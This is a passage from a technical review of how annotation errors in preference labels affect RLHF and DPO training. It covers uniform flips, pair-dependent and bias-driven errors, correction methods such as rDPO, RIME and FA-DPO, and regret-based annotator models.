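Flips raise the number of labels a learner needs. When a choice is nearly even, they multiply the margin P − ½ by 1 − 2ε but leave each label about as random as before. The number of labels needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 for 10% flips, 4 for 25% and 25 for 40%. The increase is larger for lopsided pairs. Estimating a 95% preference takes about 17 times as many labels with 25% flips, even if the learner knows the flip rate.

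Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive the same factor for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods when the two kinds of example are hard to distinguish. When they are easy to distinguish and labels are plentiful, accuracy stays nearly flat until the flip rate nears one half. They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise statements that express a given attitude, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for an attitude whose two kinds of statement were far apart in the model's internal representation (a distance of 18.3) than for one where they were closer together (5.1).

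### Correcting for a known flip rate

A learner that knows ε can undo the distortion on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the version for DPO, called robust DPO or rDPO. For a label that favours A, it replaces the usual loss L(A ≻ B) with

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,L(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The terms in the wrong direction cancel when averaged over the random flips, and the result equals the loss on clean labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies chance variation, and the formula breaks down at ε = ½ because the labels then contain no information.

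Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the gaps instead. If an ordinary reward model fitted to flipped labels predicts a gap Δ, the true gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = \ln\frac{e^{\Delta} - a}{1 - a\,e^{\Delta}}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With 25% flips, a is one third, and the correction restores the fitted gap of 0.47 in the table above to 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues build this correction into the training loss, so the model learns the true gaps directly. Their loss amounts to assuming the flip model from the start, much as Christiano and colleagues did when they allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer. Half of random answers are correct by chance, so this is equivalent to a 5% flip rate.

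The flip rate is usually unknown. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm, but they assume that the better answer would always win without flips. The guarantee fails for close pairs. If people prefer A 70% of the time, nobody flips a label, and the learner assumes that 25% of labels are flipped, it will infer that they prefer A 90% of the time.

### Finding the flipped labels

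Other methods look for individual wrong labels. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, compares each label with the current reward model's prediction. It measures their disagreement by the KL divergence, which for a definite choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model gives the recorded answer.

RIME derives its cutoff from the model's loss on labels already accepted as correct. If the loss on correct labels is at most ρ, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^−ρ, so a wrong answer gets at most 1 − e^−ρ. The conflict score of a wrong label is then at least −ln(1 − e^−ρ), or roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, the cutoff is about 2.35, which would flag any label the model gives a probability below 9.5%. RIME adds a tolerance to this cutoff, because a correct label can also conflict with the prediction when the agent starts behaving in a new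 way, and reduces the tolerance as training goes on.

RIME leaves labels that score above the cutoff out of that update of the reward model, unless the score exceeds 3 ln 10. In that case the model assigns the recorded answer a probability below one in a thousand, and RIME reverses the label and trains on it. This method does not work with an untrained reward model, so RIME first trains the model to reward unfamiliar situations, using the same signal that drives the exploration phase.

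Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with flip rates from 10% to 30%. Its average return on the four-legged walker was 416, compared with 209 for PEBBLE, and its average success rate at pressing a button was 86%, compared with 50%. It did no better than PEBBLE on a running task. With 10,000 labels, success on the button task still fell from 99.9% at 10% flips to 38.8% at 30%, and doubling the number of labels raised it to only 80%. The formula for near-even choices implies that 30% flips require four times as many labels as 10% flips, so doubling them should recover only part of the loss.

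This kind of detection works because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If errors are spread evenly, most labels on any type of pair are correct, and the wrong ones contradict the pattern. If annotators keep making the same mistake on the same type of pair, the network learns the mistake as a general pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that RIME often does much worse under such errors. *ROPO* (2024) defends a single flip probability on the grounds that the order of the two answers is arbitrary, so swapping them turns one kind of error into the other. This is a good reason to treat "first better" and "second better" alike, but not to assume that all pairs are equally error-prone.

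RIME's tests also made flips unusually easy to find, because the scripted teacher made no other errors. Real annotators sometimes choose the worse of two similar answers, and a flip on such a pair looks the same. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how much this limits the detection of flips. Suppose each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the annotator otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1, and the detector knows the true gap d. With one label per pair, even the best detector is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^d), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every flip among n labels requires gaps of about ln n or larger, which is about 10 for 20,000 labels.

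Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME's agent still learned to do several backflips in a row, and clearly outperformed PEBBLE's. If every answer had been equally likely to be flipped, the 100 answers would have carried about as much information as three error-free ones, which seems far too little to teach a backflip. More likely, the students erred mainly on close pairs, or they judged the jumps on something that the expert reward function leaves out.

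### Flip rates in language-model training

The B-Pref teachers suit video clips better than text, because readers don't usually judge an answer by its last few words. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, therefore designed three kinds of error for language models: uniform flips, Bradley-Terry choice noise, and normally distributed errors added to each answer's score. An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the correct labels. They tuned each kind of error to produce the same shares of wrong labels, from 5% to 50%, and trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to write summaries and chatbot answers.

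When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, 10 more percentage points of error lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This matches the theory, since the margin 1 − 2ε shrinks by a quarter when the flip rate rises from 10% to 20%, but by half when it rises from 40% to 45%. Training still helped slightly at 45% and did harm at 50%.

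At equal error rates, the three kinds of error did about the same amount of damage. This is surprising if label flips distort large gaps and choice noise mostly affects small ones. The measure may not show the difference, because it counts a win the same whether the better answer wins by a little or a lot.

Gao, Alon and Metzler could remove some kinds of error more easily than others. They kept only pairs for which the gold model gave one answer a probability above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, this improved the results under choice noise and under score errors, even though it discarded more than half the data. It did not help with flips, which are just as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. In practice nobody has the gold model's probabilities, so a real filter would probably work less well.

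Most other studies flip labels in public datasets that already contain errors. For HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgements on chatbot answers, Im and Li cite an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels are wrong, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share at 39%. When *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that its model rejected, the win rate of a DPO-trained model over its starting point rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. So at least some of those labels were probably wrong.

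When two sources of evenly spread flips combine, their margins (the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones) multiply. If 25% of the labels are already wrong, flipping another 20% at random leaves a margin of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 35% wrong labels in total, and flipping 40% leaves 45%. In the studies below, the labels are already noisy at 0% added flips. In the experiments of Wang, Liu and colleagues on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO won 85.4% of comparisons against its starting point with no added flips, 80.4% with 20% and 69.8% with 40%. With their corrected loss, it won 90.8%, 90.4% and 85.6%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that a DPO-trained model ranked 63.6% of pairs correctly with no added flips and 55.2% with 40%.

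Luo and colleagues compared several remedies for flipped labels, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO without added flips, so a win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. Label smoothing and rDPO used the true flip rate. PLC-DPO and their own RW-DPO estimate how suspect each label is from the model's predictions, and RW-DPO can ignore or reverse the most suspect labels.

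| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction, and rDPO recovered only part of the loss. The two methods that treat labels individually lost nothing, but they did so without reliably finding the flips. RW-DPO marked about 30% of the flipped labels as suspect, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates were just as good. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added, so some of their advantage must come from something other than undoing flips.

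*PLC-DPO* (2026) reports better detection for the same method. With 20% of labels flipped, the method rated a flipped label as more suspect than an untouched one 73% of the time. The suspicion score in *PLC-DPO* accumulates throughout training, whereas Luo and colleagues computed theirs from the finished model, which may already have memorised many of the wrong labels.

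## Errors that depend on the pair being compared

RIME relies on label flips being equally likely for all kinds of pairs. People probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. For example, two clips of a walking robot can look almost identical, and a fluent answer can contain a false claim that few readers notice. To simulate such mistakes, an experimenter needs an error rate for each pair instead of one rate for all pairs.

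### The error function

Li and colleagues write N(A, B) for the probability that the label for the pair A and B is wrong. If P is the probability that the annotator would choose A without this error, the recorded label favours A with probability

$$Q = (1 - N(A,B))\,P + N(A,B)\,(1 - P)$$

This is the formula for label flips with N(A, B) in place of ε. Uniform flips are the special case where N is the same for every pair. Bradley-Terry choice noise is another case, with N = 1/(1 + e^{βg}) for an annotator who would otherwise always pick the better option, where g is the size of the reward gap. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies the same rule to annotators who report which of two preferences is stronger, so errors are most common when the two preferences are similar in strength.

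In general, the error function N can depend on anything about the two items, including features unrelated to reward. It can therefore average 10% across all pairs and still exceed one half on some kinds of pair. On those pairs the majority label is wrong, and collecting more labels makes the learner more confident in the wrong preference. This kind of failure cannot occur when labels are flipped at a uniform rate below one half.

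### Error types for robot control

Li and colleagues start from error-free labels, computed from the task reward, and reverse some of them according to several rules.

One rule simulates an annotator who confuses similar behaviours. The probability of a wrong label, N, grows as the distance D between two clips shrinks. For example, N = min(1, 1/D²) gives 25% at a distance of 2 and 1% at a distance of 10. In their experiments, Li and colleagues instead use a cutoff chosen to produce the desired share of wrong labels. They measure distance either on the raw numbers that describe each clip or after a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, has compressed them. For the running task, it reduces 1,150 numbers to 128.

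Another rule targets pairs that differ greatly in a selected feature. On the walking and running tasks, this feature is the average force in the joints, since violent movements can look unstable and mislead the viewer. If Δ is the difference in average force between the first clip and the second,

$$N(A,B) = \sigma\big(b\,\ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and b a scaling constant. Li and colleagues require N to be symmetric, meaning that the order of the clips makes no difference, but this formula isn't. With b = 1 and a force difference of 1, the error probability is two thirds if the more forceful clip comes first and one third if it comes second. It is hard to see what human weakness this represents.

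The uncertainty rule uses the learner's own reward model. It reverses the labels on the pairs for which the model predicts the smallest reward gap, on the theory that pairs that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Mixtures add two scores,

$$\text{score} = \alpha\, s_{\text{feature}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

and reverse the labels on the pairs that score highest. Finally, an adversarial rule reverses the labels whose wrong versions contradict the reward model least. No real annotator could follow it, because it requires knowing both the right answers and the learner's predictions.

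### How the errors affected training

Li and colleagues trained RIME on three simulated locomotion tasks: Walker (a two-legged figure walking), HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged figure running) and Quadruped (a four-legged figure walking). The first two used 1,000 labels and Quadruped used 4,000. For each error type, they made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong and trained five agents. The table gives the average final return and the standard deviation across the five runs when 30% of the labels were wrong.

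| Error falls on | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 313 ± 194 |
| Similar clips (raw distance) | 517 ± 228 | 381 ± 106 | 214 ± 135 |
| Similar clips (VAE distance) | 663 ± 173 | 369 ± 163 | 230 ± 152 |
| Clips that differ in force | 625 ± 94 | 440 ± 86 | 216 ± 70 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure of | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 195 ± 118 |
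| Mixture of raw distance and uncertainty | 369 ± 169 | 295 ± 132 | 156 ± 129 |
| Mixture of force and uncertainty | 338 ± 201 | 403 ± 50 | 130 ± 67 |

In HalfCheetah, uncertainty-based error cut the return from 473 to 182. With 40% of labels wrong, agents trained with this kind of error barely moved, averaging a return of 2, compared with 309 under uniform error. In Walker, errors on similar clips did less harm than uniform error. With 40% of labels wrong, agents averaged 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they fell on all pairs equally.

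These two contrasts are fairly reliable, since the HalfCheetah difference at 30% is about 4.6 times its standard error and the Walker difference about 2.7 times. Many other contrasts are less reliable. On Quadruped with 10% errors, all eight pair-dependent types led to lower average returns than uniform error, but none of the differences reaches twice its standard error. Based on averages alone, pair-dependent error did more damage than uniform error in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. For the mixture of force and uncertainty, Li and colleagues also chose α separately for each task and error rate and call the chosen values optimal. If "optimal" means most damaging, this tuning made the mixture look worse relative to uniform error, which has nothing to tune.

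Results on three robot-arm tasks were just as mixed. In the hammer task with 10% of labels wrong, the average return was 1,378 with errors on similar clips and 4,058 with uniform errors. In the button-pressing task with 40% of labels wrong, the average return was 2,907 when errors depended on how far the arm had moved and 1,238 when they were uniform.

The damage from a wrong label depends partly on how much the two clips differ in reward. Similar clips often earn similar rewards, so an annotator who confuses them usually gets only a small difference wrong. This probably explains the mild effect in Walker. On some tasks, though, similar clips can earn very different rewards. For example, two hammer swings can follow nearly the same path while only one hits the nail.

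The effect of an error also depends on whether the learner can detect it. RIME treats labels as suspect when they strongly contradict its reward model. If the model gives each of two clips a probability of one half of being preferred, the conflict score for either label is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7, far below the cutoff of 2.35 in the earlier example. RIME therefore accepts wrong labels on these pairs, where correct labels would be most informative.

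The uncertainty rule is harsher than real confusion. To make 30% of labels wrong, it mislabels all of the 30% most uncertain pairs. An annotator who couldn't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time, so they would have to guess on about 60% of the pairs to reach the same error rate. Someone who is always wrong about hard pairs is systematically misled rather than confused. The low return in HalfCheetah is therefore better evidence about the effect of misleading cues than about the effect of indistinguishable clips.

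The harm an error type does also depends on the algorithm. Li and colleagues repeated the tests with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which tries to detect errors. SURF often did worst, probably because it trains its reward model partly on labels the model itself predicts, which multiplies any mistake it has learned. RUNE was the most stable. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Pair-dependent error can't be the only reason, because PEBBLE averaged 535 and RIME 363 on Walker with 30% uniform flips, the error RIME was designed for. At this rate, errors on similar clips lowered PEBBLE's score more than uniform ones did (361 against 535), the reverse of RIME's result, but the spread between runs is too large to be confident about this.

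### Errors made by vision-language models

The rules above are guesses about which pairs confuse people. To study errors that nobody designed, Li and colleagues used vision-language models (language models that also accept images) as annotators. Three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL compared pairs of images from CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. For each model, they also trained an agent on labels with the same share of uniform errors. Returns closer to zero are better.

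| Parameters | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform errors at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

If 45.8% of labels were flipped uniformly at random, a learner would need at least 140 times as many labels as it would without errors. Yet the policy trained on the small model's labels was far better than the one trained with uniform errors, because most of the model's mistakes fell on nearly identical images, such as one pole leaning slightly left and another slightly right. Its labels were much more reliable when the poles clearly differed, and those are the pairs from which an agent learns to keep the pole up. The models could also answer that they were unsure, in which case the learner dropped the pair.

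For the two larger models, uniform errors did less harm than the models' own errors, which contradicts the idea that a vision-language model's mistakes are generally benign. Li and colleagues ran these models with only one random seed, so the differences may be due to chance.

The models also compared pairs of images from a task in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal. They were wrong on 30% to 46% of pairs, and no agent learned the task. Some of these mistakes had a different cause. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal but partly hidden, and the model judged it to be outside the picture. The difference between the two images was easy to miss, although it was decisive for the task.

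### Small differences and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, bases a theory on the distinction between two kinds of hard comparison. The two options may be almost equally good, or an important difference between them may take effort to find, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. In both cases the labels split nearly evenly, which implies a small difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model.

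Xing's model gives each pair its own β. The log-odds that the annotator chooses A over B are

$$\ell(A,B) = \eta(A,B) + \beta(A,B)\,\big(r^*(A) - r^*(B)\big)$$

Here r* is the reward the annotator would assign after considering everything relevant, and β(A, B) measures how much of the difference in r* between A and B affects the annotator's choice. The term η covers influences unrelated to reward, such as the order of the answers. The model is inspired by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people make a mental effort only where the benefit seems to justify it.

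If β is the same for all pairs and η is zero, β only rescales the rewards. If β varies, the learner can rank options wrongly even when a majority of annotators prefers the better option in every pair. Xing gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose B's advantage over C is obvious but A's advantages over both are hard to see, so the log-odds are 2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over each of the others. Then 88% of annotators prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to each of the others. A Bradley-Terry learner fits three scores to these percentages as closely as it can. The best fit is about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because its large margin over C raises its score more than A's small margins over B and C raise A's.

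More labels can't fix this, because the example already assumes exact percentages. The learner also can't tell from the labels which pairs were hard to judge, because a small gap with a high β produces the same percentages as a large gap with a low β. Even when the learner knows β, low attention increases the number of labels needed. By Xing's lower bound, finding the better of two options with 95% reliability when the gap is 1 takes at least 4 labels if β = 1 and at least 324 if β = 0.1.

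However, varying attention produces a detectable pattern in the data. In the example, the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 2.4, but the log-odds for A over C are only 0.4, a mismatch that no set of scores can reproduce. Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, they made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling error alone (p = 0.008). Varying attention is only one possible cause, because the votes pool many people and prompts. If some users value coding help and others value style, their combined votes can form the same pattern.

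Some errors cannot be detected from the annotators' choices. If annotators give every confident answer a fixed bonus, their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the learned reward includes the bonus.

### Errors tied to length and readability

For language models, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulates errors that depend on the length of the two answers, their perplexity (how unlikely the wording is according to a language model, a rough sign of difficult prose) and the reward margin between them. A logistic function turns these features into an error probability for each pair, and the simulator reverses the label whenever this probability exceeds 0.8. Xu and colleagues adjust the function until the desired share of labels is wrong. The function's initial weights are random, so these experiments test whether a learner can cope with errors that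 follow some pattern, not whether people make more mistakes on long answers.

FA-DPO estimates an error probability for each pair while it trains the language model, and uses this estimate in place of a fixed ε. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model correctly ranked clean test pairs from UltraFeedback. rDPO corrects for a single, known flip rate.

| Method | 0% added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
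|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

With 40% wrong labels, both DPO and rDPO ranked pairs about as well as chance, while FA-DPO's accuracy barely fell. Uniform flips would not allow this recovery. If the labels on one recognisable kind of pair are all wrong, reversing them gives the learner as much information as correct labels would. FA-DPO reverses labels when it estimates that their error probability is above one half. Pair-dependent errors can therefore do more harm than uniform ones if the learner ignores the pattern, but they are much easier to correct if it detects the pattern.

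The conditions made it easier for FA-DPO to find the error pattern. Xu and colleagues let it use only length so that it would differ somewhat from the simulator, but length was still one of the features that determined the errors, and both FA-DPO and the simulator used a logistic function. Real annotators are also unlikely to be wrong on every pair of one kind and right on the rest.

Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well the trained model writes. On UltraFeedback, the ordinary DPO model's answers beat those of its starting model in 67.0% of comparisons when no errors were added and 64.4% with 40% errors, although its ranking accuracy had fallen to 51.9%. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, both measures fell. The win rate dropped from 87.0% to 26.9% for ordinary DPO and from 88.7% to 78.6% for FA-DPO.

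### Estimating error rates in real datasets

Experimenters often rely on estimates for public datasets to choose a realistic error rate. The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Pan, Yang and colleagues examined five datasets with the program Cleanlab, which flags an example when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

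| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Kind of label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People (Reddit votes) | Choice between two answers | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Choice between two answers | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | Rating of each answer | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | Rating of each answer | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | Rating of each answer | 1.4% |

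A flag means that the classifier disagrees with the label, and either could be wrong. The figure for UltraFeedback doesn't measure human mistakes, since GPT-4 produced the ratings in that dataset. A low rate there may only mean that one model can predict another's ratings.

The gap between the top two rows and the others corresponds to the kind of label, not who supplied it. Pan and colleagues' reward models score each answer without the alternative. Their count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of pairs in its training set, so each answer apparently entered the analysis separately, labelled good if the annotator chose it and bad if not. But when a person chooses between two good answers, the rejected one is labelled bad even though it is good. A classifier given only that answer is likely to predict "good", and the program then flags a label that was correct as a comparison.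 The 47.8% for SHP is about what one would expect if a single answer gave the classifier almost no information about whether it had been preferred.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trains ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. If their average prediction goes against the recorded label, the label may be wrong. Labels that the models strongly supported also tended to agree with GPT-4's verdicts. However, as with Coste and colleagues' ensembles, models trained on the same labels share any systematic mistake in them, so this method mostly finds isolated errors.

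Removing suspect labels can help. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports better RLHF results when the reward model is trained only on pairs with a clear, learnable preference than when it is trained on the full dataset. But such pairs would be easier to learn from even if every label were correct, so the improvement may not come from removing wrong labels.

Many contested labels are probably not mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted annotator disagreements into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as unclear instructions or differing tastes in style. Simulating HH-RLHF by flipping 39% of labels at random is therefore likely to add too many errors and to spread them over pairs on which people rarely disagree.

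### Simulated cognitive bias

Psychologists have documented mistakes that most people make in the same direction. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, who was concerned with discrimination as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

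In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues simulate annotators who make such mistakes. They use questions designed to elicit known biases and pair each correct answer with the answer the bias suggests. The simulated annotator prefers the biased answer three times and the correct answer once for each question. The error rate N is therefore 75% on every pair, so a learner that follows the majority preference will learn the bias.

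Their remedy lowers β for suspicious labels. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias, and the label receives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The larger of the two datasets, CogBias, uses k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A label with D = 0.3 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets β = 0.05, so the formula works almost like a filter.

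The loss for one label is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ is the predicted advantage of the chosen answer. When the two answers have equal scores, each label raises the score of its chosen answer in proportion to β. With one correct label of weight β₁ and three biased labels of weight β₂, the correct answer ends up ahead only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. A fixed β cannot meet this condition because it gives all four labels the same weight.

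On 2,900 test questions from CogBias, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 42.4% correctly before training, about 1.7% after training with fixed β, and 67.6% after training with adjusted β. When biased and correct labels were equally common in training, accuracy was 47.9% with fixed β and 82.7% with adjusted β. With five biased labels for each correct one, it was 1.8% and 53.5%. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, adjusted β clearly beat fixed values (49.2% correct against about 10%), but its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

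The method needs outside information that does not appear in its formula. The judge for CogBias sometimes rated the correct answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues therefore used 20 annotated examples for each of the 29 bias types, 580 in total, to find the types where this happened, and reversed the judge's scores for those types. They also chose k and θ by how well the resulting β separated correct from biased labels on validation data. Applying the same correction to ordinary preference data would require knowing which bias each comparison might trigger, which is not recorded in such data.

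After this calibration, the judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Training helped almost only on the bias types that the judge could detect. For the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. It is unclear what the human labels contribute, because when the judge recognises the biased answer, the weights make the correct answer win however many simulated annotators preferred the biased one. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, which might have done equally well.

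Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, also let β vary, but tie it to how reliably people are likely to judge a given comparison. According to Horter and colleagues, this reliability can be estimated from a model's prediction of the difficulty or from signals such as the time an annotator spent. Singhal and colleagues found that this approach led preference models to give more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods do in a setting where annotators are often unreliable.

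Horter and colleagues argue that such an approach discards useful labels, because someone who answers a misleading question correctly has provided especially good evidence. In a test on their smaller dataset, the model was 9.4% correct when β depended only on how misleading the question was, about the same as with a fixed β, and 54.6% correct when β depended only on the chosen answer. The first result was unavoidable with their data, however, because a β that depends only on the question gives the one correct label and the three biased ones equal weight, so the model learns to prefer the biased answer. Singhal and colleagues' approach needs easier comparisons that people mostly get right, from which the model can learn that accuracy matters and apply this to the hard cases. Horter and colleagues' simulation had no such comparisons, because every question was misleading.

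Both methods assume that people's true preferences differ from the ones they express. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule an explicit choice risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-established psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts that save people effort should not be carried over into systems whose advice many users will accept with little questioning.

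The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where anyone can verify the right answer, but weaker for choices that have no right answer. Someone who prefers a cautious medical answer to a bolder one may be overreacting to a small risk or may care more about safety. The judge would have to decide which from the prompt, the answers and the label alone, without access to the person's reasons.

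## What the annotator judges: outcomes, decisions, beliefs and missing information

An annotator who makes no random errors can still mislead a learner that assumes a different standard of comparison. Suppose one clip shows a reckless move that happens to succeed, and another shows a sensible move that fails. An annotator who judges outcomes prefers the first clip, and one who judges decisions prefers the second. A learner that assumes both annotators judge outcomes will misinterpret the second annotator's label.

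### Partial return and regret

Most simulated annotators for robot and game control judge results. They add up the rewards at each moment of a clip and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. (B-Pref's myopic teacher gives later moments more weight, but it too adds up rewards.) Researchers call this the partial-return model, because the total covers only part of an episode:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t r_t(A) - \sum_t r_t(B)\Big]\Big)$$

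A clip's total reward does not reflect where the clip starts or what it leads to. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped, which reduces its reward. The partial-return model predicts a preference for the first clip because the crash would come after the clip ends.

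The same work proposes the regret model, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Write V*(s) for the most reward an agent can expect to collect from situation s onwards. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip that runs from situation s₀ to situation s_H is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t(A) + V^*(s_H)\Big)$$

The bracket contains what the agent earned in the clip plus the most it could still earn afterwards. Regret is therefore the amount the agent lost through its decisions. It is zero for a flawless clip and positive for any other. The annotator tends to prefer the clip with less regret:

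$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)]\big)$$

If every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, two clips of two moves each have the same partial return, −2, even when the agent walks towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. If both clips start five moves from the goal, V*(s₀) = −5. After two moves towards the goal, three remain, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two moves away, seven remain, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A partial-return annotator would choose at random, while a regret annotator with β = 1 would pick the first clip 98% of the time, and most people would probably prefer that clip too.

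When chance plays a part, the formula above credits the agent for luck. The general version compares each action with the best one available at that moment:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Q*(s, a) is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts perfectly afterwards. The advantage of the action is Q* − V*, so regret is the negative sum of the advantages. One annotator in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* compares two actions by the future reward lost by taking each one, which makes it a regret annotator for clips of a single action.

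### What each kind of label can teach

Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble and get 11 or −10 with equal probability. Gambling is worth 0.5 on average, so it has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. If the prize drops to 9, gambling is worth −0.5 and the regrets swap. In both cases, an error-free partial-return annotator prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so a learner cannot work out whether to gamble from any number of these labels. Choice noise would help, because it reveals how far apart the returns are.

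Partial-return labels have another gap that noise does not fix. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but it can reverse the aim of the task. For example, the best agent heads for the goal when each move earns −1, but avoids it to keep collecting reward when each move earns +1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that an unlimited number of regret labels always identifies a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, with or without noise.

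The researchers tested this advantage in 100 randomly generated versions of a small delivery game. Each model labelled random clips of three moves, and a learner then fitted a reward function to those labels, assuming the model that had produced them. Labels from the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every number of labels, with and without choice noise. Because models produced the labels, the test is not evidence that people follow either model.

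The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the game, in which a van on a ten-by-ten grid earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. Each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing workers who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

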